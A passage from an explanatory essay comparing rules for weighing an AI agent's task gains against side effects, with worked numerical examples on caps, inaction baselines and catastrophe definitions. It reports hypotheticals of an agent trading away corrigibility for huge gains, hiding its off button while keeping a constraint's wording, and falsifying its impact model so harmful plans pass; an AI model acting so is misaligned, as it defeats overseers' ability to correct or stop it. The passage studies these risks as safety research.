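The designer could correct for severity by giving each objective an extra weight. To set the weights, the designer would have to judge, at least roughly, how much worse a broken leg is than a scratched table. Smith and colleagues doubt that anyone can make this kind of judgement precisely.

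### When the gain is very large

With C's loss recorded correctly, SFELLA gives strong protection against it. For C to beat doing nothing, the task gain g must satisfy

ln(1 + g) > exp(4) − 1 = 53.6

so g must exceed about 2 × 10²³. If B is also available, g must exceed about 9 × 10²³. For comparison, an agent using LELA accepts the same loss for a gain above about 57, and one using SEBA for a gain above 16. ELA never accepts it.

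Still, an enormous number is a safeguard only if the agent cannot reach it, which again depends on the units. Suppose an agent has the task of increasing economic output and scores 1 point per dollar. A gain of 100 trillion dollars, somewhat less than the world produces in a year, would outweigh a loss of about 3.5 on one objective.

The gain can even be very unlikely. When the agent applies the curve to Q-values, a one in a million chance of gaining 10³⁰ points counts as a gain of 10²⁴, which is enough for SFELLA to accept C's certain loss. If the agent applied the curve to each outcome before averaging, the same chance would be worth only about 0.00007.

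Capping the task score removes the problem of unlimited gains. If the task can be worth at most G, an agent using SFELLA never accepts a single loss greater than

ln(1 + ln(1 + G))

unless another objective improves as well. The limit is about 2.1 for a cap of 1,000, 2.7 for a million and 3.4 for a trillion. A designer who sets the cap far too high therefore loses only a little protection, provided that the losses are on the right scale.

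Ben Smith has conceded that without a cap his approach could fail in this way. He imagined a system told to maximise economic output while also pursuing safety objectives, including corrigibility, which means letting people correct it or switch it off. The potential economic gain might be so large that the system would sacrifice its corrigibility. A concave function makes this less likely, but he acknowledged that any economic objective without a limit could eventually override a safety objective. He thought it unclear whether competing values can be traded off both simply and safely.

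One remedy he considered is to make corrigibility an absolute constraint, which no gain can outweigh. This seems right for a few harms that no plausible benefit would justify. The designer doesn't have to estimate how large the gain might become, and an error in the task's units can't make the harm acceptable.

The constraint is hard to state. Smith gives the example of an agent that never stops anyone from pressing its off button but hides the button where nobody can find it, which satisfies the wording of the constraint but defeats its purpose. He suggested instead rewarding the agent for increasing corrigibility, for example by making the off switch easy for as many people as possible to reach. But the agent can then trade corrigibility against other quantities again.

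Krakovna and colleagues rejected a ban in the omelette example, but they accept that constraints work well when we know exactly what the agent must avoid. A constraint also needs to allow a small probability of harm. Otherwise nearly every useful action will violate it, as with the robot that always had some chance of breaking the vase.

### Harm from doing nothing

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* points out that doing nothing can be disastrous in any task that needs continuous control, such as driving on a highway. The stepwise inaction baseline is especially unsuitable there, because it compares each action with what would happen if the driver let go of the controls at that moment. The ordinary inaction baseline can also fail. If the system takes over from a person while the car is moving, doing nothing from then on also ends in a crash.

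In another example with invented scores, a car is entering a bend and will crash unless it steers. If the designer counts the outcome of doing nothing as zero, the crash scores zero on every objective. Steering scores +100 for protecting the passengers and −0.05 on each of 20 side objectives, such as tyre wear, fuel and noise. Maximin and leximin therefore let the car crash. ELA does too, because it values the gain at no more than 1 and the small losses add up to 1.025. SFELLA values steering at about 3.6, so the car steers.

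Now suppose zero means that nobody is hurt and nothing is worn. The crash scores −100 and steering scores −0.05 at worst, so an agent using maximin, leximin or ELA steers. As in the cold room, only the designer's choice of zero has changed, but here it determines whether the agent saves the passengers under these three rules.

Some impact measures can also misjudge tasks that take several steps, because they predict delayed effects by assuming that the agent will take its next action and then do nothing. A robot replacing a fuse, for example, must first take out the old one, and if the forecast stops there, the robot appears to leave the house without power. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* discusses this problem and suggests basing the forecast on what the agent would really do next. Naiff and Goel raise the same concern about any task in which a sudden stop is harmful.

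An agent can also do harm by forgoing a benefit, though this is harder to notice. The *Challenges* paper gives another example, in which an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases, compared with an idle plant. One reaction might produce a small amount of mostly toxic waste, and another a larger amount of harmless oxygen. The toxic reaction incurs the smaller penalty. The system keeps the plant shut if the penalty is weighted heavily, and may release poison if the weight is lighter. If the system also discovered how to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, a penalty on all impact would discourage it from doing so.

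Separate signed objectives for toxic waste and carbon dioxide would distinguish these cases, but they bring back the question of how to combine the scores. Under leximin, a plant that could remove a million tonnes of carbon dioxide would still do nothing if removing it slightly increased the noise next door.

Naiff and Goel argue that it is safer to overestimate impact than to underestimate it, because an overestimate only makes the agent less capable. They also consider counting an action as impactful if it has a high impact on any one person. Both ideas are reasonable when people can do without the agent's help, but much less so if the agent is driving, or if it serves a million people and a slight disturbance to one of them would stop it from helping the rest.

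### Guarantees relative to inaction

Jessica Taylor's minimax agent never takes an action that it expects to score worse than shutting down on any candidate utility function. In the bend example, this guarantees only that nobody expects to fare worse than in the crash. A driver who brakes late and hits the barrier at half speed may satisfy it. The guarantee doesn't require the car to stay on the road, although a good enough rule will pick that option if it is available.

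Part of the problem is that having no agent can lead to a different outcome from having an agent that does nothing. Without an AI driver, a human would usually drive the car, but if an AI driver does nothing once it is in control on the highway, nobody steers.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the first of these meanings. Its baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent, and it calls an agent that does worse than this detrimental. A robot that knocks over a vase is detrimental but not catastrophic. To measure how bad a result is, the paper adds a second reference point, the orthogonal value, which is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want. In the video game Minecraft, where a player may have spent a long time building a city, that course of events might be a world of randomly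 placed blocks.

Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

When η is 0.1, the agent has undone at least a tenth of the difference between the world people would have had and a world unrelated to their wishes.

In the gridworld example, the orthogonal value is 0 and the baseline value is about 7.8. About 4.1 of the baseline value comes from the good state in which the agent finds the world, and about 3.7 from the improvements that people would go on to make. An agent that froze everything as it found it would look perfect under the starting-state baseline, but it would score 4.1, losing 47% of the difference between the orthogonal and baseline values without damaging anything.

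Marklund and colleagues expect the baseline to be better than the orthogonal value in realistic cases, but admit that one can contrive exceptions. If the world starts out close to what people detest and their own activity makes it worse, the baseline is bad, and doing no worse than it is a weak standard for an agent. The definition also averages over the designer's uncertainty about people's preferences, so an agent could count as beneficial and still score badly on some of the utility functions that Taylor's rule would protect.

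Taylor's guarantee is also limited because it applies to what the agent expects, which may differ from what happens. Suppose the robot can move a heater from the hall to the study. This helps the cat by 1 point if it is in the study and harms it by 1 point if it is in the hall. If the robot thinks both locations are equally likely, the expected change is zero and the rule allows the move. The owner can see that the cat is in the hall, and so knows that moving the heater will harm the cat.

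Taylor's answer is to give the agent everything its designers know. But even if they manage to write it all down, the agent may then be unable to learn any more about which utility function is correct. If so, it can't use later clues, such as the 75% reliable one in her example, to find actions that benefit every candidate function. She saw no clear way to avoid this without weakening the guarantee.

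Even with good information, the agent has to calculate both the baseline and its own impact from an imperfect model of the world. Naiff and Goel worry that it could gain by altering that model until a harmful plan appeared to have little impact. They think this incentive might be stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because a false estimate of impact would free the agent to pursue its real goals. The more actions a rule vetoes, the more the agent stands to gain from a false estimate, so a strict veto may be less secure than it appears from the arithmetic. They found little research on the problem.

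### Matching the rule to the setting

When harm is irreversible and little is lost by waiting, the agent can use a strict rule, such as leximin or a tight safety threshold, and ask a person when it gets stuck. The designer shouldn't tune a weight by trial and error here, since the first mistake may be permanent. The threshold agent's success in Sokoban, where SFELLA usually failed, modestly supports putting safety first.

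A plain sum or SFELLA is less risky when the harm is reversible. If a vase can be replaced for 30 pounds, its price gives a usable exchange rate, and a wrong estimate loses money rather than a life. When the agent could pick dropped bottles up again, the plain sum did slightly better than both SFELLA and the threshold rule. The penalty should add the harms together, because averaging them makes one large harm look small. The repair also has to happen soon because, as Naiff and Goel note, undoing a change long afterwards can do severe harm if other people have since made decisions that rely on it.

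When delay is harmful, replacing the baseline may matter more than changing the rule. The designer can score actions against a policy that experts already trust, such as slowing down within the lane and stopping at the roadside. An agent that rejects all its other options then follows this policy instead of letting go of the wheel, which makes paralysis much less dangerous, even under leximin. The *Challenges* paper mentions such expert-designed policies but warns that they take time to build and aren't always feasible, and it describes safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem. There is no time to ask a person in the middle of a bend, so the designer has to decide beforehand what the agent should fall back on.

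Many agents will face all three conditions at once. A household robot might break a cup, injure a child or leave a pan to burn. The most promising design for such an agent seems to combine firm limits on a few grave, permanent harms, a sum or soft maximin function for everything else, and a fallback that is safer than stopping immediately. In the four-option example, a limit of 1 point on any single loss rules out C, and an agent using a plain sum then chooses B whether or not A is available.

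If the designer leaves a grave harm off the list, the agent will treat it as something a large enough gain can outweigh. Adding more limits makes such an omission less likely, but each new limit can also wrongly veto an action, and with enough of them the agent goes back to doing nothing.
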